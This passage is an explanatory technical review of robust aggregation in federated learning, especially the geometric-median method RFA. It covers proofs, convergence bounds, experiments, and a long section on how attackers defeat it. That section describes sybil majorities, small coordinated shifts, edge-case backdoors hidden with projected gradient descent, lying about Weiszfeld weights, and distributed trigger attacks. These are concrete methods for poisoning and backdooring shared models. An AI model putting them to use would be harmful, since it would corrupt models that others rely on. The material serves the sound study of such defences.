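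Personalisation works only if clients take part repeatedly, or at least train their private parameters between rounds. In a system with millions of phones, the server selects most phones too rarely for them to take part repeatedly.

### Available software

Pillutla and colleagues have released versions of RFA for two machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch. In TensorFlow Federated, switching from federated averaging to RFA takes little more than replacing the function that builds the training process. A separate package, *geom_median*, computes only the geometric median. It uses the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm and can run on GPUs.

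Other libraries include the geometric median with different settings. ByzFL's *Geometric Median* uses the smoothed algorithm with three passes and a default ν of 0.1, which is 100,000 times the value in Pillutla and colleagues' experiments. If all the updates in a round lie within 0.1 of one another, this default turns the geometric median into a plain average. Updates often shrink during training, so users may need to choose a smaller value. OpenFL, a framework for federated learning, uses Weiszfeld's method with at most four passes by default and a stability setting of 0.00001.

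The ByzFL and OpenFL functions take a list of the clients' vectors, so whoever runs them needs access to every update. A server that uses them gets the geometric median's resistance to outliers without the extra communication, but gives up the privacy of secure aggregation.

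## What has been proved and measured about RFA

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui proved that corrupted clients can move the geometric median only a limited distance in any one round, and that training with RFA converges for a simple class of models. They also tested RFA on three datasets. Their proofs and tests concern the model's overall accuracy, so they provide little evidence about how well RFA resists backdoors.

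### What corrupted clients may do

In Pillutla and colleagues' corruption model, corrupted clients hold a share ρ of the total weight, with ρ less than one half, and can send any vector. They may know the shared model and every honest client's data and update, which is far more than a real attacker would know. This corruption model covers broken sensors, data poisoned before training, data that an attacker changes in every round, and updates made up without any training.

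The only restriction is that every client must follow the aggregation protocol. Pillutla and colleagues exclude full Byzantine behaviour because a client that breaks the protocol can move the result anywhere.

The analysis assumes a family of acceptable data distributions and counts any client whose data falls outside it as corrupted, even an honest one. A clinic with very unusual patients could therefore count toward the corruption limit of one half. A broader family excludes fewer such clients but weakens the convergence guarantee.

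### How far the geometric median can move

Let θ be the corrupted clients' share of the weight in a particular round. Choose any reference point z, such as the average of the honest updates, and let r be the distance from z to the farthest honest update. The geometric median v then satisfies

|v − z| ≤ r × 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)

The proof takes only a few steps. Let D be the distance from z to v. Every honest update is within r of z, so it is at least D − r from v. Moving from z to v therefore adds at least D − 2r to the distance from each honest update. The same move can shorten the distance to a corrupted update by at most D. Since v has the smallest weighted total distance, the move can't increase the total:

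(1 − θ)(D − 2r) − θD ≤ 0

Solving for D gives the bound, which doesn't depend on where the corrupted updates lie. If the server stops early, while the total distance is still ε above the minimum, the bound on |v − z| rises by ε/(1 − 2θ).

Pillutla and colleagues also use a smaller factor, (1 − θ)/√(1 − 2θ), in their 2019 convergence proof. This factor follows from the balance of forces described earlier, in which the corrupted clients' combined pull is at most θ.

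| Corrupted share, θ | Basic factor | Smaller factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.06 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 1.34 |
| 0.49 | 51 | 3.61 |

Both factors give worst-case limits. In the earlier example of four honest clients at the corners of a square and one attacker, θ is 0.2 and each honest update is 0.71 from the centre. The limit on how far the geometric median can move from the centre is 1.89 with the basic factor and 0.73 with the smaller one, but the attacker at (100, 100) moved it only 0.41.

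### Why a result close to the honest updates can still contain a backdoor

The bound limits how far the result moves but not in which direction. An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor with a small change in the right direction, repeated over many rounds.

Suppose there are many clients of equal weight, and each honest update consists of a shared part and an individual part of length 1. The individual parts are at right angles to one another. One client in ten is malicious and sends the shared part plus a vector of length 1 towards the backdoor, at right angles to everything else. The malicious updates are then no farther from the centre than the honest ones. A plain average moves 0.10 towards the backdoor, while the geometric median moves 0.11, so RFA lets through slightly more of the backdoor than federated averaging.

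Pillutla and colleagues also use the bound on distance to bound the model's loss, which measures its average error on the clients' data. This second bound has the same gap, because if a trigger never appears in honest clients' data, a model can have a low loss on those data and still give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present.

### Convergence for least squares

A bound for one round doesn't show that training eventually produces a good model, so Pillutla and colleagues analysed least squares. In least squares, the model predicts a number by multiplying fixed features by its parameters, and training minimises the squared error. The features can come from a neural network only if that network stays unchanged during training, so the theorem doesn't cover training a whole deep network.

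Each client i has its own ideal parameters, wᵢ*, and its labels equal the ideal predictions plus random noise. The best parameters for all the clients together are w*. In the version of the theorem where clients double their number of local training steps every round, the expected squared error after T rounds satisfies

E|w_T − w*|² ≤ |w₀ − w*|²/2ᵀ + C/(1 − 2θ)² × (dσ²T/(μτ2ᵀ) + ε²/m² + Ω²)

Here w₀ is the starting model, d is the number of parameters, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, τ is the number of local steps in the first round, and m is the number of clients per round. The constant μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum, ε is the error in computing the geometric median, and C is a fixed constant.

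The error from the starting model halves every round, and the error from noisy labels also shrinks towards zero. Computing the geometric median more exactly or using more clients per round reduces the ε²/m² term. The last term, Ω², comes from differences between clients and doesn't shrink with more training.

Ω is the largest distance between any two clients' ideal parameters, multiplied by a number that measures how differently their inputs are distributed. This number is 1 when the inputs have the same covariance and larger otherwise. If two hospitals treat very different patients but the same symptoms imply the same risk in both, their ideal parameters are equal and Ω is 0. If the same symptoms imply different risks, Ω is positive and RFA may never reach the best shared model.

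In a 2022 poster, Pillutla and colleagues call this error unavoidable and cite a lower bound from robust statistics. But that bound is proportional to ρ², so it is zero when no clients are corrupted, while the Ω² in their own theorem remains. Part of the error therefore comes from using the geometric median. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the geometric median almost ignores the one that treats a rare disease, even if all ten are honest.

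### How many clients each round needs

The server picks clients at random, so by bad luck a round can contain a much larger share of corrupted clients than the whole population does. The theorem gives every client equal weight and requires the corrupted share to stay at or below θ in every round. This happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of clients per round is

m ≥ ln(T/δ)/(2(θ − ρ)²)

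Suppose 10% of all clients are corrupted, training lasts 1,000 rounds, and the operator wants a 99% chance that the corrupted share never exceeds 30% in any round. Then ln(1,000/0.01) / (2 × 0.2²) gives about 144 clients per round.

Allowing a corrupted share of up to 45% would reduce this to 47 clients, but the factor 1/(1 − 2θ)² in the error bound would rise from 6.25 to 100. If 40% of all clients were corrupted, keeping the share in every round below 45% would take 2,303 clients. The guarantee therefore requires far more clients and has a much looser error bound well before half of all clients are corrupted.

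The theorem also asks for far more local training than real clients usually do. Doubling the number of steps in every round multiplies it by about a million after 20 rounds. If the number stays constant instead, the error from noisy labels never disappears. The first round alone must have at least

τ ≥ 4κ ln(128κ/(1 − 2θ)²)

steps, where κ can't be smaller than the number of features. With 784 features and θ = 0.3, this is about 42,000 steps. In Pillutla and colleagues' tests on images with 784 pixels, a typical client took about 20 steps per round. Those tests used a different loss function, so the comparison is only rough, but the theorem clearly can't account for RFA's results under such brief local training.

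Unequal dataset sizes weaken the guarantee further, because they multiply Ω by the ratio of the largest client's weight to the smallest's. In the dataset of Shakespeare's characters, where the smallest client has 90 examples and the largest has 70,600, this ratio is nearly 800.

### The original experiments

Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA between 2019 and 2022 on models that were small even then:

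| Dataset | Task | Clients | Clients per round | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Recognise handwritten letters and digits | 1,000 writers | 100 | Linear or convolutional network |
| Shakespeare | Predict the next character of a text | 628 roles in plays | 50 | Recurrent network |
| Sent140 | Classify tweets as positive or negative | 877 Twitter accounts | 50 | Linear |

Each client's data came from one writer, role or account, so the data were non-IID in a more natural way than in Fung and colleagues' tests of FoolsGold, which gave each client a single class. The server also sampled clients at random in every round, as a cross-device system would.

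The experiments used three kinds of corruption. In data corruption, the corrupted clients trained on negatives of the EMNIST images, on Shakespeare's text in reverse, or on tweets with the opposite labels. In Gaussian corruption, they sent random noise on about the same scale as an ordinary update. In omniscient corruption, they knew all the honest results and chose their own so that the average became the negative of what it should have been.

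This table gives the main accuracy figures, in per cent. In the rows with corruption, the corrupted clients held a quarter of the total weight.

| Test | FedAvg | RFA | One-step RFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, linear, no corruption | 64.3 | 62.9 | – |
| EMNIST, linear, data corruption | 41.2 | 52.8 | 51.4 |
| EMNIST, convolutional, omniscient corruption | about 0 | 63.0 | 67.9 |
| Sent140, linear, no corruption | 65.0 | 64.7 | – |

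RFA's advantage was greatest under omniscient corruption, which is the easiest kind for it to resist. If the honest clients all sent roughly the same vector and a quarter of the clients were corrupted, each corrupted client would have to send that vector multiplied by −7 to reverse the average. The geometric median is designed to limit the influence of such distant points. Pillutla and colleagues designed this attack to damage an average and didn't test one meant to damage the geometric median.

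Data corruption is a more demanding test because the corrupted updates come from ordinary training. RFA was 11.6 percentage points more accurate than federated averaging on the linear EMNIST model, but it gave little or no advantage on the deep networks. For the convolutional network, one possible reason is that the negative images kept their correct labels. A flexible network can learn to recognise both versions of a letter, but this is much harder for a linear model, because a pixel that counts towards a letter in one version counts against it in the other.

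Without corruption, RFA lost 1.4 points on the linear EMNIST model, less than 0.4 on Shakespeare and 0.3 on Sent140. The Sent140 gap disappeared when Pillutla and colleagues distributed the tweets evenly among the clients. This agrees with the theorem, in which the lasting error comes from differences between clients.

The number of clients per round also mattered. On the linear EMNIST model, 50 clients were enough when there was little corruption, but some runs with 10 or 50 clients failed completely when omniscient corruption affected a quarter of the weight. At that level of corruption, with ten clients of equal weight, at least half of the clients in a round would be corrupted about 8% of the time, and the geometric median's guarantee doesn't apply to such rounds.

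Pillutla and colleagues compared RFA with other robust rules only on Sent140 with reversed labels. RFA did better than the coordinate-wise median, norm clipping and the trimmed mean, although they set the trimmed mean using the exact level of corruption. Multi-Krum, which they set using the same information, was more robust than RFA. But it requires access to every client's update, so RFA's advantage over it is privacy rather than robustness.

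### Results of the two variants

A closer approximation to the geometric median doesn't always produce a more accurate model. One-step RFA was only 1.4 points less accurate than full RFA with data corruption on the linear EMNIST model, and was 4.9 points more accurate with omniscient corruption on the convolutional network.

Personalised RFA, which lets each client keep some parameters private, made a larger difference. On the linear EMNIST model, it raised RFA's accuracy from 62.9% to 69.9% without corruption, and from 52.8% to 66.4% when data corruption affected a quarter of the weight. Corruption lowered the personalised model's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary one.

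The geometric median explains only part of the accuracy of personalised RFA. Personalisation raised the accuracy of federated averaging to 70.1% without corruption, slightly above personalised RFA. On Sent140, the personalised versions of the two methods were almost equally accurate even with corruption. Private parameters can help a client compensate for a damaged shared model, whichever aggregation rule produced it.

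None of these experiments included a backdoor. Pillutla and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test data, so a model that had learned a hidden trigger could have scored as well as one that hadn't. Their results support RFA as a defence against faulty devices and crude attempts to ruin a model, but they don't include attack success rates for targeted poisoning.

### What later theory adds about clients that differ

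Later work has extended the theory beyond least squares. *Federated Learning Resilient to Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity* (2024) analyses a method based on the geometric median and proves that it approaches, to within some error, a point where the gradient is zero. At such a point, no small change to the parameters would noticeably improve the model, though a larger one might. The error depends on differences between clients, noise in their gradients and the accuracy of the median. As in RFA, the attackers must hold less than half of the data.

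*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter version of the one-round bound. It multiplies the same factor, 2(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ), by the honest updates' average distance from their mean instead of the largest distance, so one honest client with unusual data weakens the bound much less. The proof above leads to this version if it uses each honest client's own distance instead of r.

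They then analyse a training method in which clients send running averages of their gradients and the server takes a step of fixed length. The proof guarantees that the gradient shrinks, but only to a floor of four times the factor multiplied by ζ, which measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. The floor is 9ζ with 10% of clients corrupted and 24ζ with 40%. When all clients have the same data distribution, ζ and the floor are both 0.

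Even a better proof can't remove such floors entirely if it relies only on a standard definition of robust aggregation. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a case with two honest clients in which an aggregation rule meets this definition but makes training minimise the wrong function. The same happens when the clients send running averages of their gradients.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that differences between clients also reduce the share of attackers that any method can withstand. They allow the average squared difference between the honest clients' gradients and their mean to be as large as

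G² + b² × (length of the mean gradient)²

G measures the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and b measures how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee a bounded error once the attackers' share reaches 1/(2 + b²). This threshold is one half when b is 0, one third when b is 1, and one sixth when b is 2.

The proof describes two situations in which the server receives the same information but different clients are honest. The server can't tell which situation it is in, so any model it chooses is wrong in at least one of them. Below the threshold, the unavoidable error is proportional to

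G² × θ/(1 − (2 + b²)θ)

With b = 1, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 30% makes this error six times as large.

This is consistent with the geometric median's breakdown point of one half. In a single round, the median stays within a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread, but that spread can become very large over many rounds. It is also consistent with Pillutla and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem's error bound includes the distance between the clients' ideal parameters, which can be arbitrarily large in Allouah and colleagues' worst cases.

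According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), when honest clients fall into distinct groups, the geometric median can be a compromise that suits none of the groups and slows training. A result near the middle of the honest updates therefore isn't necessarily useful to any honest client. Federated averaging also produces a compromise, so this isn't a reason to prefer it.

*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Zhao, Yu and Wan, 2024) addresses the error that the geometric median makes even without attackers. Its rule minimises squared distances to nearby updates and ordinary distances to those beyond a threshold. When all clients hold equally large datasets, this is the same calculation as RFA's smoothed geometric median with a much larger minimum distance, ν. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold close to the distance expected between honest updates, so the server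 mostly averages honest updates and limits the influence of only the more distant ones.

Zhao and colleagues prove an error bound for clients that differ moderately. Two of its terms come from those differences. One is proportional to the attackers' share, and the other shrinks as the number of equally sized clients grows. The bound therefore avoids the lasting error that remains in RFA's theorem even when every client is honest.

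All these guarantees limit the damage to the model's overall training objective. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that replacing the average with a robust rule such as the geometric median isn't enough to limit even that damage, because specially designed attacks can get past the standard rules.

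## How attackers get past RFA

RFA limits how far corrupted clients can move the geometric median in one round, as long as they hold less than half of the weight and follow the aggregation protocol. Some attacks break one of these conditions. Others meet both but use harmful updates that are no more extreme than those from honest clients.

### A majority of sybils

Sybils that hold at least half of the weight in a round can set the geometric median by all sending the same vector. The vector can have any length, so the attacker can replace the shared model by sending the unscaled difference between its own model and the current one.

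RFA does not check for collusion. Each extra copy of an update pulls the aggregate further in the same direction, so the similarity that lowers a client's weight under FoolsGold helps an attacker under RFA. Fung and colleagues' largest test had 990 sybils and 10 honest clients. Under RFA with equal weights, those sybils would hold 99% of the weight.

This limit applies to other rules too. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) considers a round in which half of the clients send one vector and half send another. Even if the server knows that all honest clients send the same vector, it can't tell which half is honest, so its error can be arbitrarily large. FoolsGold avoids this problem only by assuming that honest clients differ from one another. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification,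 which is the kind of check that Fung and colleagues assume is missing.

Sybils need half the weight only within a single round, and random selection can give them that even when they hold less than half overall. If 30% of all clients are sybils and the server picks ten clients of equal weight, at least five of the ten are sybils in about 15% of rounds. With 50 clients per round, sybils reach half in only 0.24% of rounds, but one such round is enough to replace the model.

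An attacker may not need sybils. Unless the server weights all clients equally, a single client can reach half of the total weight by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

Sybils can also control the result with less than half of the weight if they ask for a smaller change. Take the simplified case from the convergence discussion, in which honest updates share a common part and each has an individual part of length 1, at right angles to the others. Suppose that sybils with a share θ of the weight all send the common part plus the same shift of length D, at right angles to everything else. At the sybils' vector, the honest clients' combined pull is (1 − θ)D/√(1 + D²). The geometric median therefore equals the sybils' vector when

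θ ≥ D/(D + √(1 + D²))

| Length of the sybils' shift | Weight at which the median equals their vector | Shift of a plain average at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 31% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.46 |

Under RFA, attackers with 9% of the weight can get all of a small shift into the model, about eleven times as much as a plain average would let through. They could get nearly the same effect against a plain average by sending a larger update, but that would be easier to spot.

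### Small shifts that add up

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) built an attack on robust rules that hides malicious updates within the normal variation among honest ones. Honest updates differ because clients train on different batches. For each parameter, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values, and all report a value a modest distance from the mean. Some honest clients report more extreme values, so the attackers' values aren't outliers. When data are IID, the attackers can make these estimates from their own clients' data, without seeing anyone else's updates.

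The coordinate-wise median is the simplest case. If 24 of 50 clients are malicious, they can control the median of a parameter as long as two honest clients have values farther from the mean in the same direction. If honest values follow a normal distribution, the attackers can report a value about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean and still control the median.

The geometric median depends on distances measured across all parameters together. If attackers shift every parameter by one standard deviation, their updates are about as far from the centre as a typical honest client's. Honest updates deviate in many directions, so their deviations largely cancel, while the attackers' shifts all point the same way and add up.

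Baruch and colleagues didn't test the geometric median. They tested Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, a rule that combines the two, with 12 malicious clients out of 51. To plant a backdoor, the malicious clients kept every parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. The results for a trigger in the corner of the image were:

| Rule | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
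| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the malicious updates with 39 honest ones. The simplified calculation above suggests that RFA would have done badly, since attackers with 12/51 of the weight can move the geometric median by the full amount of any shift up to about 0.32. The average did worse than the other rules only when the researchers allowed larger changes on MNIST.

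The same method can greatly reduce a model's overall accuracy. With 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, the CIFAR-10 model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging, 45% under the trimmed mean and 66% under Krum.

A small shift matters most late in training. At first, honest clients' updates mostly point in similar directions, so their average is long compared with how far individual updates lie from it. As the model improves, the average shrinks, but small batches keep the individual updates scattered. In the simplified case, attackers with 20% of the weight can move the geometric median by about 0.26 times the distance between an honest client's update and the honest average. Once the honest average is shorter than that shift, moving the median in the opposite direction makes the model worse.

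Karimireddy and colleagues tested RFA against this attack. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and computed the geometric median with three passes of Weiszfeld's method. The classifier lost a lot of accuracy under every robust rule they tested. They reported losses of 20% to 60% in their conference slides, although the slides give the dataset as MNIST and the similar graph in the paper gives it as CIFAR-10.

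Their version of RFA takes the median of single gradients, whereas Pillutla and colleagues' version combines models that clients have trained for several steps. The geometry is the same, but extra local training changes both the length and the scatter of the updates, so the size of the loss may differ. Other papers also use the name differently. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), a study of adaptive poisoning, describes RFA as computing the geometric median and then selecting the clients within a threshold, a step that isn't part of the original method.

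### Why one round at a time isn't enough

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that rules without a memory can't eliminate the error from such attacks. A simplified version of their proof compares two situations in which 100 clients train a model with one parameter. In the first, all the clients are honest. In any round, each has a 10% chance of sending −10 and otherwise sends 0, so the true average is −1. In the second, the honest clients all send 0 and ten malicious clients send −10.

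The server receives about ten values of −10 and ninety of 0 in both situations. It should count the −10s in the first, where there are no attackers, and ignore them in the second, where there are. But a rule that uses only the current round's values must give the same answer in both. The geometric median is 0 each time, so it wrongly ignores the −10s when there are no attackers. An average includes the −10s each time, so it wrongly counts them when there are attackers.

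A record of who sent what would settle the question, because the −10s come from different clients each round in the first situation and from the same ten in the second. Without such a record, the expected error in the model's loss has a lower bound proportional to

δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. More rounds of training don't remove this error. The theorem covers RFA, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum, since none of them keeps a history.

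A server that runs RFA under secure aggregation can't keep such a record, because it never learns which client sent which update. Clients can provide some of the history themselves by sending running averages of their gradients. But history helps only if malicious clients keep the same identities between rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if different clients can be malicious in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Sybils that keep rejoining under new names could therefore undermine a memory added to RFA, much as they undermine FoolsGold's.

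More recent backdoor tests also show that repetition works against RFA. Dao and colleagues ran five multi-shot attacks. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate at the end of the attack ranged from 54% to 100% under RFA. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, four of the attacks exceeded 96%, but the fifth reached only 0.1%. RFA can therefore stop some persistent attacks, but operators can't rely on it to do so.

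### Differences between honest clients

RFA can also fail when every client is honest. Suppose 51 clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is 1. If one client switches from 1 to −1, the median jumps to −1, while the average only falls to about −0.01. A result that represents the average client would be close to 0, even though no client sends a value near 0.

The median can be wrong even when the two sides aren't evenly matched. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of values between 1 and infinity that follow a power law, in which large values are rare but pull the average up. The mean is 1.5 and the median about 1.26, and adding more clients doesn't close the gap. They prove that on some simple training problems, plain averaging reaches the best model but RFA never does, however many clients take part and even if all of them are honest. They expect the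 problem to be smaller on standard image tasks with large batches, where the noise is close to a normal distribution, than on language tasks or data with many rare classes.

The problem appeared in an experiment on a version of MNIST in which each digit had half as many examples as the one before. Sixteen honest clients held random samples of this data and trained on one image at a time. RFA reached 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Since most gradients came from those two digits, the geometric median stayed near those gradients and the model didn't learn the other eight digits.

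Larger batches solve the problem if every client has a similar mixture of digits, because each gradient then reflects the whole mixture. They don't help if each client has only one or two digits. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested this by sorting the digits and dividing them among the clients in order:

| Test on MNIST | Average, non-IID | RFA, IID | RFA, non-IID |
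|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker, some digits much rarer than others | 98.75% | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Mimic attack by 5 of 25 clients, all digits equally common | 92.73% | 92.92% | 78.93% |

In the first test, the most common digit made up about half of the data, so about half of the clients had only that digit. Their updates were similar and held about half of the weight, so they influenced the median as much as a group of sybils would. The test images had the same imbalance as the training images, so the 82.60% overstates the model's performance. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 87% on those images but only 30% if all ten digits were equally common.

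This is an extreme division of the data. RFA lost little accuracy in Pillutla and colleagues' tests without corruption, where clients' data differed in more natural ways. The loss may be larger when the model has to learn individual differences. *DARTS* (2025), which studies attacks on recommender systems, reports that the geometric median often makes recommendations much worse, possibly because it gives too little influence to clients with unusual but informative preferences.

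The mimic attack, in the second row of the table, exploits these differences. All the malicious clients send copies of the same honest client's update. Each copy is identical to an honest update, so the server can't detect the attack by testing updates one at a time. The copies give that client's data too much influence relative to the other honest clients' data.

That test had 20 honest clients, two for each of the ten digits. Suppose updates for different digits are at right angles and have the same length. Without an attack, each digit contributes 10% of the combined update. If five malicious clients copy a client with 3s, the 3s contribute 28% under plain averaging and about 38% under the geometric median. The median amplifies the imbalance because it moves towards the largest cluster of similar updates.

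RFA's accuracy varied a lot across the three runs of the mimic test, with a spread of about 9 percentage points around the mean of 78.93%. Its mean was still higher than that of the coordinate-wise median (64.27%) and Krum (37.33%). With IID data, the attack had almost no effect on any of the rules, because the copied update was then representative of all clients' updates.

In practice, a client couldn't copy an update exactly, because clients can't see each other's updates. Sybils could approximate the attack by training honestly on data similar to the target's, as in bad mouthing under FoolsGold. This similarity reduces the target's influence under FoolsGold but increases it under RFA.

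### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) attacked RFA with backdoors that only rare inputs activate. They call an input an edge case if its probability under the normal data is very small. They exclude inputs with zero probability because those are easier to detect. Their examples include photographs of Southwest Airlines planes that the attacker labels as trucks, 7s from old Swedish church records labelled as 1s, and positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative.

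Rare inputs help the attacker because few honest clients have correctly labelled examples of them. The geometric median may let through only a small part of the backdoor in one round, but the next round starts from the slightly poisoned model. Most honest clients have no data that directly contradicts the backdoor, so their training corrects it only slowly, if at all. The attacker can add a little more whenever the server selects it.

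In the simpler version of the attack, the malicious client follows the normal training procedure on a mixture of edge cases and ordinary examples. In the stronger version, it also alters the training procedure. Whenever its model moves more than a fixed distance from the shared one, the client pulls it back within that distance, a method called projected gradient descent. The resulting update contains the backdoor but isn't unusually large.

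Wang and colleagues tested both versions against RFA, Krum, Multi-Krum, norm clipping and a defence that adds random noise to the model. Their tests included one on CIFAR-10 with 200 clients and one on tweets with 1,948 clients. The server selected ten clients per round, and an attacker took part in one round out of ten. With a carefully chosen distance limit, the projected version got past every defence. The simpler version also worked against RFA and norm clipping, but on CIFAR-10 Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped it because training on the poisoned data made its updates unusually long.

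RFA's failure here fits the earlier calculation, in which the geometric median let through slightly more of a backdoor than an average did. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that the attacker inserted the backdoor gradually. Less frequent attacks took longer but still worked given enough training.

The attack was weaker when honest clients also held some of the rare images with the right labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. An operator could reduce the risk by recruiting clients with more varied data, but would have to make sure the defence didn't discard their updates. Krum never selected the updates of ten honest clients who had correctly labelled Southwest planes, because it rejected updates based on unfamiliar data, whether they came from honest clients or attackers.

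### The link to adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to rule out in principle. They connect backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, deliberate change that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. A backdoor instead changes the model so that it gives the wrong answer to the original input.

Suppose that a change of length at most ε to each of k rare inputs is enough to produce the attacker's answer. The theorem concerns fully connected networks and says that, under certain conditions, the attacker can get the same answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of one layer by at most

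ε√k/ρ

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs for all the examples. ρ is small when those inputs are nearly redundant. If ε is 0.1, k is 100 and ρ is 2, a change of length 0.5 is enough.

The proof writes the conditions on the layer's new weights as linear equations. The weights must give the same output as before for every ordinary example, and the output that the adversarial version would have produced for every rare one. If the layer's inputs for these examples are linearly independent, the equations have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies the bound.

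So a small change to the parameters of a model with adversarial examples can be enough to give it a backdoor. The geometric median limits large changes, but a change this small could fit within the normal spread of honest updates. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the size of the change, and this bound grows as the rare inputs become harder for the layer to distinguish from ordinary ones. This is one reason for the attacker to choose inputs unlike the rest of the data.

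The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The layer's input vectors can be linearly independent only if they have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, which would mean more than 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that an attacker can find them by training or that RFA will let enough of the change through. The experiments are better evidence on both points.

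The server also can't rely on finding the backdoor afterwards. Wang and colleagues prove that checking whether a network agrees with the correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, and a particular backdoor may still be easy to find.

### Cheating between Weiszfeld steps

The attackers described so far all follow the aggregation protocol. Pillutla and colleagues acknowledge that RFA's guarantee doesn't cover clients that lie about their Weiszfeld weight or change their vector between passes. A single client can exploit this even if it holds only a small share of the total weight.

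In the earlier example of four honest clients at the corners of a square and an attacker at (100, 100), the guess before the third pass is (2.05, 2.05). The honest clients' Weiszfeld weights add up to about 0.38, and the attacker's correct weight is about 0.0014. If the attacker instead claims that its distance from the guess is no greater than the minimum of 0.000001, its weight is 200,000. The third pass then returns almost exactly (100, 100), instead of the (0.97, 0.97) it would return with the correct weight.

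The server can see evidence of this lie in the sum of the weights, which it needs for the division. The sum would be about 200,000 instead of 0.38. But an honest client whose update happened to be very close to the guess would produce the same sum, and secure aggregation hides which client caused it.

The attacker can avoid the trace by reporting its correct weight, so that the sum of the weights looks normal, and changing its vector instead. With a weight of 0.0014, it would have to send about (26,000, 26,000) in the last pass to move the result to (100, 100). To set the result exactly, the attacker would need to know what the honest clients are sending, but it can already work out roughly where their updates lie from the guesses that the server broadcasts before each pass.

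A server could look for a sudden jump between the last two guesses, or limit the length of the final result. Either check would catch a move to (100, 100), but could miss an attacker who aims for a backdoored update of ordinary length, because the result would look like a normal step in training.

More passes don't help, because the attacker can behave honestly until the last one. The experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues don't test this kind of cheating. Their attackers each send one update per round, so their RFA results are for attackers that follow the aggregation protocol.

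## Both defences against the same backdoor attacks

A change that helps an attacker evade one of these defences may make the attack more vulnerable to the other. For example, perturbing sybils' updates to hide them from FoolsGold also moves them away from the honest updates, which lowers their weight under RFA. Testing both defences against the same attack is therefore more informative than testing them separately.

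### Splitting the trigger among several clients

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) designed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which makes malicious updates both less extreme and less alike. The attacker divides a trigger into pieces, such as four short bars of white pixels in the corner of an image. Each malicious client adds only its own piece to some of its images and labels them with the attacker's chosen class. No client trains on the whole trigger, but the shared model learns to respond to it because the server combines the clients' updates. In one test, none of the four pieces alone changed the model's answer for a handwritten 4, but all four together made it answer 2.

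A simplified case shows how splitting the trigger helps attackers against RFA. Suppose the trigger has four pieces, and each adds a component of length 1 to a client's update, at right angles to the others. Every update, honest or malicious, also has a component of length 1 from the client's own data. One attacker who uses the whole trigger then has a poisoned component of length 2, while four attackers with one piece each have poisoned components of length 1.

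In a round of ten clients, a plain average contains each piece at a strength of 0.10 in both cases. The geometric median reduces this to about 0.05 for the single attacker, whose update lies far from the others, but only to about 0.08 for the four split updates, which are closer to the honest ones.

FoolsGold should easily catch four clients that all use the whole trigger. If training towards the same wrong label adds another shared part of length 1, their similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. If each client uses only one piece of the trigger, they share only the label part, and their similarity falls to 1/3, or 0.33. This is below the 0.38 at which FoolsGold starts to reduce a client's weight when honest clients are very different from one another.

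### DBA against RFA and FoolsGold

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and a set of 1.8 million loan records divided by US state. Each round had ten clients. Four of them were malicious in the image tests and three in the loan test, and the same malicious clients took part in every round. For comparison, a single malicious client used the whole trigger, with about the same total number of poisoned pixels.

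DBA did better than the undivided attack under both defences. With RFA on Tiny-ImageNet, the undivided attack failed for at least 80 rounds, while DBA succeeded. On the loan data, both attacks worked, but the undivided one took over 20 rounds longer. With FoolsGold on MNIST, DBA reached a success rate of 91.55% by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the undivided attack.

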